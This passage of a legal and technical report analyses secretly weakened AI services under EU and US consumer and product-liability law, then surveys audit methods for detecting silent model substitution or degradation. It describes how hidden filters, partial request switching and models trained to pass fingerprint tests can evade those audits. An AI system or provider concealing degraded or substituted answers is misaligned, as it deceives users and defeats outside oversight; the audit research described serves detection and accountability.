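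Article 10 of the draft would ban deceptive design by every business with an online interface, much like the ban that now binds only online platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The ban would cover the contract-review assistant, although its operator could still argue that cutting text on a server does not involve the interface.

Another article covers AI agents that can conclude contracts for consumers. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has let it act alone. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the law firm William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". The article excludes financial services, so the duty would not apply to an assistant that bought the sponsor's legal insurance in Case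 D. The duty would apply if the sponsor sold phone contracts and the assistant could sign the subscriber up for one. An assistant that only recommends a sponsor's product would fall under the older rules on hidden advertising.

The Commission could also investigate some cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises a digital rights group, thinks the draft leaves too much work to users.

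In early December 2026 the Act was still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which have to agree on the text, had not yet taken positions when it appeared. The rules would start to apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. Even if lawmakers finished within a year, which would be fast, the rules would not apply until late 2028.

### What a subscriber may expect from the service

The Digital Content Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/770*, 2019) requires a digital service to be in conformity, meaning it must match both the contract and what a consumer may reasonably expect. Applying this test does not require deciding what a seller's silence means. A service can fail it even if the seller acted honestly and did not know anything was wrong.

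Article 7 contains the subjective requirements, which come from the contract. The service must have the quality, features and functions the seller agreed to, and must suit any special purpose the customer mentioned and the seller accepted. A contract that names a particular model would entitle the subscriber to that model. The operator in the test cases promised no accuracy figure, so this article gives subscribers little help in Cases A and C unless the contract describes the service in more detail.

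The objective requirements in Article 8 apply even if the contract does not mention them. The service must be fit for the normal purposes of its type, and have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that a consumer may reasonably expect. Public statements count toward that expectation, including those made by businesses further up the supply chain. The developer's published test scores could therefore count against the operator, unless the operator shows, for example, that the scores could not have influenced the purchase. The service must also match any free trial. If the assistant was right 90% of the time during the trial, a paid version that is right 82% of the time could be challenged.

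The operator's best defense is that its accuracy is "normal" for a contract-review assistant. If most such assistants are right 82% of the time, the subscriber would need a trial, the developer's scores or the terms of the contract to justify expecting more.

The seller's duty lasts as long as the subscription, so it covers an assistant that starts out well and gets worse in its eighth month.

### Changing a service during a subscription

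Under Article 19, a seller may still change its service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity, but only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the customer pays nothing extra, and the seller informs the customer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the seller must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer then has 30 days to leave free of charge, unless the seller offers to keep the old version running at no extra cost.

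The directive's preamble gives growth in the number of users as an example of a valid reason, which would help a company short of chips. But an undisclosed alteration fails the notice condition even if the reason is valid. Article 19 is the closest thing in EU or US consumer law to a direct ban on secretly weakening a paid service. Case A, in which the operator itself shortens the prompts, violates it almost by definition.

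Case C is less clear because the article restricts changes by the seller, and the operator could truthfully say that it changed nothing. Subscribers would have to rely on the general duty of conformity, under which it doesn't matter who caused the shortfall.

### A price reduction in Case C

Suppose a subscriber in Case C is a private tenant in Lyon and a court accepts that she could expect 90% accuracy. She must first let the operator fix the problem, free of charge and within a reasonable time. The operator can't restore the developer's computing power, but it might pay for a stronger model. If it refuses, or if the cost of a fix is disproportionate, she can claim a price reduction or end the contract.

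The reduction has to be proportionate to the loss of value:

reduction = price × (1 − value received ÷ value due)

If only correct answers have value, she received 82/90 of what she was due, and the reduction is $30 × (1 − 82/90), or $2.67 a month. The reduction applies for as long as the service falls short.

A wrong answer about a lease is usually worse than no answer. Suppose a consumer pays $30 a month for an assistant that gives her 20 answers, and a correct answer is worth $2 to her while a wrong one costs her $3. At 90% accuracy, the answers are worth 18 × $2 − 2 × $3, or $30. At 82%, they are worth 16.4 × $2 − 3.6 × $3, or $22, a loss of more than a quarter of the value. A court could instead estimate the value from the price of a comparable assistant.

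| Way of valuing the service | Value due | Value received | Reduction per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | $30 | $27.33 | $2.67 |
| Correct answers worth $2, wrong answers costing $3 | $30 | $22 | $8 |
| Price of a similar assistant with 82% accuracy, if it sells for $20 | $30 | $20 | $10 |

Ending the contract can be worth much more than a price reduction, especially on a long plan. Suppose the tenant paid $360 for a year, the developer made its cut after four months, and she ended the contract after seven. A price reduction for the three bad months would give her $8 by the lowest measure. By ending the contract, she would get back $150 for the five remaining months and, on a natural reading of the directive, the full $90 for the three bad ones. She can't terminate over a minor defect, but the operator has to prove that the defect is minor, which would be hard when the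 number of mistakes has nearly doubled.

Withdrawing from the contract is an easier option for a buyer who quickly regrets a purchase. According to Inside Privacy, the Court of Justice held on July 9, 2026 that a streaming offer that keeps changing is a digital service, so customers keep their 14-day right to withdraw. An AI assistant that writes new answers on demand would presumably qualify too. The right doesn't help customers whose assistant gets worse after those 14 days.

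### Clauses that permit any change

An operator would probably point to its terms, which are likely to let it change the service whenever it wants. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The rest of the contract usually remains binding. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including one that lets a seller alter a service's characteristics without a valid reason. Courts use the list as guidance but still decide whether the term in each case is unfair.

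In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat, using 21 documents archived as they stood on November 6, 2025. Four annotators worked in pairs, and both members of a pair answered the same 59 questions about a service's terms, including whether the company promised any measurable quality. In 57 instances one annotator reported something that the other had not, and in 29 the two gave different answers. These make up about a quarter of all the answers, which suggests that the documents are hard to interpret even for researchers. A team member experienced with legal terms then settled each disagreement with the pair.

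None of the six companies described its service's specific features or promised any level of quality. All disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice, although they promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. Paying customers got the same terms as free users. Anthropic's terms listed degrading the service, along with suspension and termination, as a possible response to violations, but did not explain what degrading it would involve. The developer in Case B, which silently weakens flagged requests, might want to rely on such a clause, but a user flagged by mistake has not violated the terms.

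Pandit and colleagues were right to conclude only that these terms are potentially unfair. They did not examine advertising, notices inside the apps or differences between national laws, and three of the companies updated their terms or policies soon afterward. Even a clause that appears in all six contracts may not be unfair, because a court could find that the companies had valid reasons.

The Dutch ruling against X, in which the judge disregarded a clause of this kind, is better evidence of what a court would do. The Digital Content Directive also limits disclaimers. A seller can go below the objective standard only if it tells the customer about the particular shortfall before the sale and the customer expressly and separately accepts it. A general statement that the service comes "as is" does not meet that condition, though it may still persuade subscribers that they have no claim.

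### Where conformity helps and where it runs out

When a service silently gets worse, the conformity rules fit better than the deception rules. The subscriber doesn't have to identify a false impression or show that she would have decided differently had she known, and the directive sets out how to calculate the refund. The conformity rules suit Cases A and C well, but not Case D. An assistant that favors a sponsor may read contracts as accurately as before, and a court could not easily put a monetary value on the bias. The rules on misleading omissions work better for Case D.

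In Case B, each private customer among the 600 would have a claim, but at $1.50 an answer it would be worth almost nothing unless the bad answer caused further loss. Compensation for that loss depends mainly on national law, and product liability mostly concerns physical injury and damage to property. The freelance engineer is not a consumer when she uses the assistant for work, so she has no claim under the directive unless her country has extended the rules to small businesses.

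The claim is also against the operator, because it is the seller. In Case C, the operator therefore pays the subscribers even though it did nothing wrong and did not know about the cut. The directive entitles the operator to seek redress from the business responsible, but leaves the details to national law, and the developer's contract may cap the developer's liability.

According to legalblog.ie's *Digital Content [EU]*, the directive also covers free services whose users provide personal data. The main exception is for companies that use the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law. AI companies will find that exception hard to use, since Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six declared in their terms that they train models on what users type. But free users have no price to reduce, and the right to end the contract is of little use to someone who can close the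 app.

When a defect becomes apparent during the subscription, the seller has to prove that the service was in conformity. But the subscriber still has to show that there is a defect, and one wrong answer isn't enough, because the assistant gets one answer in ten wrong even when it hasn't been weakened. A consumer organization that pooled the experience of several thousand subscribers would have a much better chance of showing that the service had changed.

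## Product liability: when a hidden alteration causes injury

A price reduction gives a subscriber only a few dollars back for a poor service, so someone hospitalized after relying on a poor answer needs a different kind of claim. Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, often even if the maker was careful. The injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them.

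### Which kind of defect

American courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like the one cracked bottle in a batch. It has a design defect if it matches its design but the design is unreasonably dangerous. It has a warning defect if it lacks a warning or instruction that would have made it reasonably safe to use.

A secretly weakened answer is rarely a manufacturing defect, because the company intended the result. Accidents fit that category better, such as the bug in September 2025 that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers and gave customers output Anthropic did not intend. A patient whose innocent question triggers a filter meant for poisoners could also argue that the developer did not intend the result. But developers know that any filter will catch some innocent people, so a court would probably treat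 those mistakes as part of the design.

Among product liability theories, design defect best fits a hidden alteration. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, and often require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. That requirement is a serious obstacle in a claim over a hallucination, because the injured person would have to show that the developer could have built a more accurate model. With a hidden filter the alternative is obvious, because the company could have refused openly or told the user which weaker model was answering. Anthropic was already doing this for questions about biology and hacking when it hid its Fable 5 safeguard for AI research.

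The same facts support a claim for failure to warn. A company that weakens an answer knows more about its faults than the user does, and a warning would take one line of text. The warnings in the company's terms that AI makes mistakes cover only accidental ones, though the company would cite them in its defense. If the developer and the operator are separate companies, a court would also have to decide which of them should have warned the user.

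### Whether an AI service is a product in the United States

Strict product liability applies only to products, and AI companies argue that they provide services. The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on the chatbots in the Character.AI app. The companies she sued asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was not a product.

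Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Garcia had complained about the content of the conversations, but she had also alleged design defects, including missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

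This distinction is a problem for a patient who received bad medical information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

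A patient who sues only because an assistant's answer was wrong is in much the same position as the mushroom eaters. But if the software flagged the question and secretly passed it to a weaker model, the patient can challenge that mechanism, which is separate from the words it produced. A cautious judge might still reject the claim because the injury happened through someone reading and believing those words. Judge Conway looked beyond the words, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

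Garcia also sued Google, and Conway let that claim proceed on the theory that Google supplied a component of the app. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model originated at Google and ran on Google's chips. A developer that supplies the model behind a health app would be easier to sue on this theory, since nobody would dispute where the model came from.

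*Garcia* is a limited precedent because Conway had to accept the allegations as true, and the parties settled before the court tested them. In July 2025 she declined to let the companies appeal early, according to the National Law Review. Lawyers who advise AI companies write in Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* that the case left open whether the chatbot was a product, which understates what Conway decided. They are right that no court has yet adopted a general theory of defects in chatbots. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, places *Garcia* in a wider trend of judges examining how software functions and how its makers designed it.

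California may take a different approach. In March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Negligence doesn't require a product, only a failure to take reasonable care. A negligence claim may be enough for many victims of hidden alteration, because a company that deliberately weakens medical answers without telling patients would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. A California judge is now coordinating lawsuits over ChatGPT that could produce a clearer answer.

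Florida has asked its courts to treat ChatGPT as a product. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, contains ten counts. Four fall under the state's deceptive and unfair practices statute. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. There is no count for a manufacturing defect.

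In its design count, Florida uses all the usual tests, alleging that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have used a safer design. The state is vague about that design, mainly suggesting a chatbot without the harmful features. A victim of hidden alteration could propose a much more specific safer design.

Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence and fostered dependence in teenagers, and that OpenAI should have limited it more. It does not accuse OpenAI of secretly altering answers. A federal judge has since sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

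The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design and failure to warn. A California law in effect since January 2026 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not classify AI as a product.

### The economic loss rule

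Even if every court agreed that an AI service is a product, product liability would do little for most people whose assistant got worse. Under the economic loss rule, it does not compensate buyers merely because a product is worth less than they paid. The Supreme Court explained why in a 1986 case about oil tanker turbines that broke down and damaged only themselves. Such a buyer did not get what the contract promised, which contract law already covers.

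The rule excludes all the ordinary losses in the four test cases. In Cases A and C, subscribers lose about $2.40 a month in value. In Case D, they may buy insurance they don't need. The rule also generally excludes money that people lose by acting on a wrong answer. A tenant whose lease renews by mistake may owe thousands of dollars in rent, but nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged. The same is true when the freelance engineer in Case B signs a bad liability clause.

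The economic loss rule has exceptions for fraud. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the California Supreme Court allowed people to sue in tort for fraudulent concealment during a contract, but only if the duty to disclose exists independently of the contract and the concealment exposes them to a risk they could not reasonably have expected when they signed. A subscriber could argue that nobody expects a paid assistant to give deliberately bad answers. Unlike the FTC, the subscriber would have to prove an intent to deceive. The rule also does not generally block claims under state consumer protection statutes, so those statutes matter more for weakened answers than product liability does.

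### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. But under the directive's preamble, a product counts as newly placed on the market when its maker substantially modifies it through a software update, so a major change could bring an existing assistant under the new rules.

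EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national legislation. In a country that misses it, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive. They have to rely on the existing national statute, which judges interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

Lawyers argued for decades over whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new directive expressly includes it, and the preamble names AI systems and clarifies that software is covered whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Hosted assistants, which dominate the market, therefore count as products.

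The companies still have an argument, because the preamble also excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for joint pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An AI company would compare its assistant's answer to that column. A patient would reply that the column was the same for every reader, whereas the assistant's software composed the answer for one person and, in a case of hidden alteration, made it worse. The patient's reading seems better, although the Court has not ruled on it.

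The directive uses one test for defects, while American courts use three. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and the needs of its intended users. If the product is meant to prevent a certain kind of harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

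The manufacturer's continuing control matters most for hidden alteration. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software, including updates or the lack of a necessary safety update, that is still within the manufacturer's control. A hosted model stays within the developer's control, so the developer in Case C could not argue that its model was safe at launch and became dangerous only after the later cut in computation.

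An injured person can sue both the operator, as maker of the finished product, and the developer, as maker of a defective component built into it under the operator's control. Neither can use its terms of service to exclude liability. American courts, too, usually reject such disclaimers in injury cases, so the broad clauses in AI companies' contracts protect them less against injury claims than against refund claims.

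The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and things used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Pure economic loss does not by itself create liability, so EU law reaches much the same result as the American economic loss rule, although an EU subscriber can get money back under the conformity rules.

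The directive's rules on evidence favor claimants. A person who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

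### A missed drug interaction

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His claim concerns inaccurate advice, but a hidden alteration could cause the same injury.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI health assistant how much ibuprofen he can take for his back before it becomes dangerous. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The assistant runs on another company's model, whose developer has added a hidden filter to stop people from researching poisonings. The filter flags the question because it asks about a dangerous dose, and the model gives a vague answer that leaves out the interaction. The man takes ibuprofen for a week and is hospitalized with a stomach bleed.

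In the United States, the plaintiff would argue that the hidden filter was a design defect and that a visible refusal was the safer alternative. He would also claim failure to warn. In the EU, he would argue that people are entitled to expect a health assistant not to hide that it is withholding safety information. He has a strong case on defect under both systems, provided the court accepts that he is suing over the software rather than the information.

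Causation is harder because the model might have missed the interaction anyway. Suppose it omits the warning in 5% of answers at full strength and 40% when weakened. Of every 100 weakened answers, 40 omit the warning, and about 5 of those would have omitted it regardless. The chance that the filter is to blame is:

1 − (5% ÷ 40%) = 87.5%

American courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so 87.5% is easily enough. The calculation assumes that weakening the model adds errors and never corrects any. On the same assumption, a subscriber who got a wrong answer in Case A or C could show only a 44% chance (1 − 10/18) that the alteration caused it. An individual victim can pass 50% only if the alteration more than doubled the error rate. Some courts also use this doubling threshold in cases about toxic chemicals.

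The man can avoid the calculation if he compares the weakened answer with a refusal rather than with a full answer. The question then is whether he would have asked a pharmacist if the assistant had told him it could not help. He would probably testify that he would have, and many American courts presume that people heed adequate warnings. The *Garcia* court explained that in Florida a person who ignored a warning label, or already knew the risk, cannot blame a missing warning. But it did not require Garcia to show that she had a history of heeding warnings.

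The EU presumptions would help him further. A judge in Germany normally has to be convinced of a causal link, and might not find 87.5% convincing. Under the directive, once he establishes the defect, the judge presumes causation if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it. A stomach bleed is the kind of injury one would expect when a warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin is missing.

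Suppose his hospital bill is $20,000 and he loses $4,000 in wages. He can recover both in either system, unlike the price of the subscription. The table compares his losses with a few others.

| Loss | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bill, $20,000 | Yes | Yes, although a public insurer that paid it may claim the money |
| Lost wages, $4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | Yes, with caps in some states | As far as national law allows |
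| Punitive damages | Possible if the concealment was reckless | Not under the directive |
| Price of the subscription | No | No |
| Extra rent after a misread lease | No | No |
| Family photos deleted by a weakened AI agent | Unsettled | Yes |

If the assistant had openly refused, he would almost certainly have no claim. A refusal leaves him where he would have been without the assistant, and he knows that he still needs an answer. If he took the ibuprofen anyway, the company would argue that he caused his own injury. He might have a case if the company had advertised the assistant as an emergency service and it refused in an emergency, but his complaint would be about the advertising or the filter's accuracy, not about concealment.

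### Whether liability would discourage safety limits

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on *Garcia*, law professor Eric Goldman suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers could eventually "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". He also thinks that early wins like Garcia's may turn out to be false hope. His warning is about lawsuits in general, but a narrower version applies to safety filters.

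The hypothetical filter in Case B catches 540 dangerous requests a month and 60 innocent ones. If one of those 60 led to a $24,000 injury every month, the developer would pay $288,000 a year in damages. If the developer switched the filter off, it might pay nothing, because poisoning victims would struggle to trace the crime to a chatbot. Liability would then penalize developers for taking precautions.

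Liability would attach mainly to the concealment, so a developer could avoid nearly all of the cost by keeping the filter and showing a refusal. A developer that removed its filter would instead face a different kind of claim, possibly a much larger one. Florida is suing OpenAI for allegedly having too few safeguards, and Garcia alleged that Character.AI lacked basic protections.

This reply answers only part of the objection. A visible filter may have to be broader, as Anthropic argued, and a company worried about liability might refuse every question about medicines. That would most hurt people who can't easily see a doctor.

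A company might also fear that replacing a hidden filter with a visible one would look like an admission that the old design was defective. In American federal courts, the rules of evidence generally bar an injured person from using a later safety improvement to prove a defect, but allow its use to show that the safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

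## How a hidden alteration can be proved

A patient who sues over a missed drug interaction, a subscriber who wants part of her $30 back, and an FTC lawyer must all show that a company changed something. From outside, they can see only the answers, and a model's answers vary even when the company has changed nothing.

### Why bad answers prove little

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but differences in chips, software and the other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly change the calculation. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to open models at temperature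 zero, on their own machines and through commercial services. The outputs never matched exactly.

Chance also makes one person's experience weak evidence that an assistant has changed. Among subscribers who ask 20 questions a month, about 13% get four or more wrong answers when the assistant is 90% accurate, and about half do when it is 82% accurate. A subscriber who had such a month couldn't tell whether the assistant had become worse. A service with 100,000 such subscribers that stayed at 90% accuracy would still give about 13,000 of them four or more wrong answers in a month.

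Companies also have trouble confirming faults from user complaints. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first reports of the 2025 bugs were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to find the bugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem in spring 2026, when staff could not at first reproduce the faults users reported.

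### Counting mistakes

The simplest evidence comes from running the same questions, with known answers, before and after a suspected change. The number of questions needed in each run is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracy before and after. The figure 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Both are conventional choices. For a fall from 90% to 82%:

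n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 291

A consumer organization could easily run 300 questions twice, but one subscriber asking 20 questions a month would need more than 14 months of answers from before the change and as many from after it. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Finding a drop from 90% to 89% would take about 14,700 questions in each run.

Someone must also have run the same questions before the change. An auditor should use unpublished questions, in case the company recognizes a well-known benchmark and runs the full model for it. Even if the company doesn't do this, a benchmark may not detect compression. Cai and colleagues found that a Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% after compression to 8 bits. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the compressed version scored higher. Customers who were given such a version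 may have lost little accuracy, but they still didn't get the version the company advertised.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a method that doesn't need correct answers. An auditor puts the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model that its developer has published. The test then measures how similar any two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It combines these counts into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

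MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity between answers within each source, then subtracts twice the average similarity between answers from different sources. If both sources run the same model, answers are as similar across sources as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose that answers of 50 tokens agree at 12 positions on average when they come from the same source, but at only 10 when they come from different ones. Before any scaling, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 20, or 4. To test whether chance could explain this result, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value that large, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

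In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting weights rounded from 32 bits to 16. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) for four Llama models. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% and passed any endpoint that matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed, far more than chance would explain, and each audit cost at most $1.

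Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One differed from Meta's published Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimizations that would alter the answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. However, the paper declares this connection and says the company did not learn of the results before publication.

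The test detects a difference in outputs, which may not be a decline in quality. A company can also fail it by adding a watermark, or by adding a helpful instruction to each prompt. A company can avoid detection by switching only some requests to a different model. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from a compressed model, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it flags an honest service.

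### Audits since 2025

Some services return token probabilities along with the text, and these reveal much smaller changes than the text alone. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, requesting one token in return. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Almost all involved models with published weights, whose users might expect the most stability. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this method would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

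The researchers asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a change came from a weaker model or new chips. The method also works only where a company returns probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. Changes made with a small trained add-on, one of the techniques Anthropic listed for its hidden Fable 5 safeguard, were hard to detect.

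*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without access to its token probabilities. The method searches for prompts that make two next tokens almost equally likely, because a slight change to the weights will then tip the model toward one of them. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one. A detected change can therefore be one the company announced.

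Other audits try to identify which model is answering. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 resellers, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them against a database of known models. Eleven endpoints did not match the advertised model. What two resellers sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial on endpoints whose models were known, this fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, false alarms would account for about one of the 11 failures at most.

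In the same study, the fingerprint did not explain a large drop in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the three resellers, even though the fingerprint identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A developer could cause a similar drop by cutting a model's reasoning, and the model's name would still be accurate.

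The newest tests are cheap enough for almost anyone to use. Miao's test of relays asks a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents, it had high detection rates across 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. But a relay could also fail because it served the right model with different settings, and the test can't identify the cause. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to an AI agent's choices of tools.

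Substitutes may also become harder to recognize, since *KBF* (2026) notes that a company can train a cheaper model to pass fingerprint tests. Innocent differences are a bigger problem for plaintiffs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared one open model across commercial providers and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of providers apart because of differences in compression and software. If nearly every provider differs from the others, a difference alone is weak evidence of deception.

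### Three requests in 10,000

All these methods have a good chance of catching a general cut in quality, such as the one in Case C, if it is large enough. But the hidden safety filter in Case B lowers overall accuracy only from 90% to 89.97%. To detect that drop, by the formula above, an auditor would need about 19 million questions in each run, or nearly ten months of the contract-review assistant's entire traffic.

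A test that looks for individual suspicious answers does better in theory. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* gives this formula for the number of requests:

m = ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (ε × q)

The share of switched requests is ε, the chance that a switched answer can be recognized is q, and the acceptable risk of missing the switch is δ. With ε at 0.0003, q at 1 and δ at 5%, the test needs about 10,000 requests. That is affordable, but the original model would have to produce a suspicious answer no more than about five times in a million to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The version that the researchers ran on commercial models used 80 requests to detect a 30% share, with 85% success on the pairs it could tell apart. The number of requests that version needs grows with the inverse square of the share, so detecting a share a thousand times smaller would take a million times as many requests,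 or 80 million.

Even a test of 80 million requests could miss the switching, because the calculation assumes that the company switches requests at random. A safety filter selects requests by subject, so a request for a random number will never trigger a filter for chip designs.

An auditor who knew which subject triggered the filter could find it quickly. She could take 20 contracts, add a paragraph about chip design to one copy of each and a harmless paragraph of the same length to another, and compare the answers. If the chip paragraph reduced accuracy from 90% to 50%, about 17 questions for each version would usually be enough to show the drop. However, she would need a reason to suspect that subject. Researchers had one for Fable 5 because of Anthropic's system card, but the developer in Case B has published nothing.

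### Fable 5's scores

Independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable 5 even when Anthropic disclosed its fallbacks to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs for it. Through the API, testers chose whether to retry a refused question on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

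The choice greatly affected scores on some tests. Vals AI, a testing company, published both scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% and came second with the fallback, but scored 55.6% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without help and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize wanted to protect its private questions.

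The problem continued with the next version. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), it scored 85.0% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallbacks, and 79.0% if tasks that used a fallback counted as failures.

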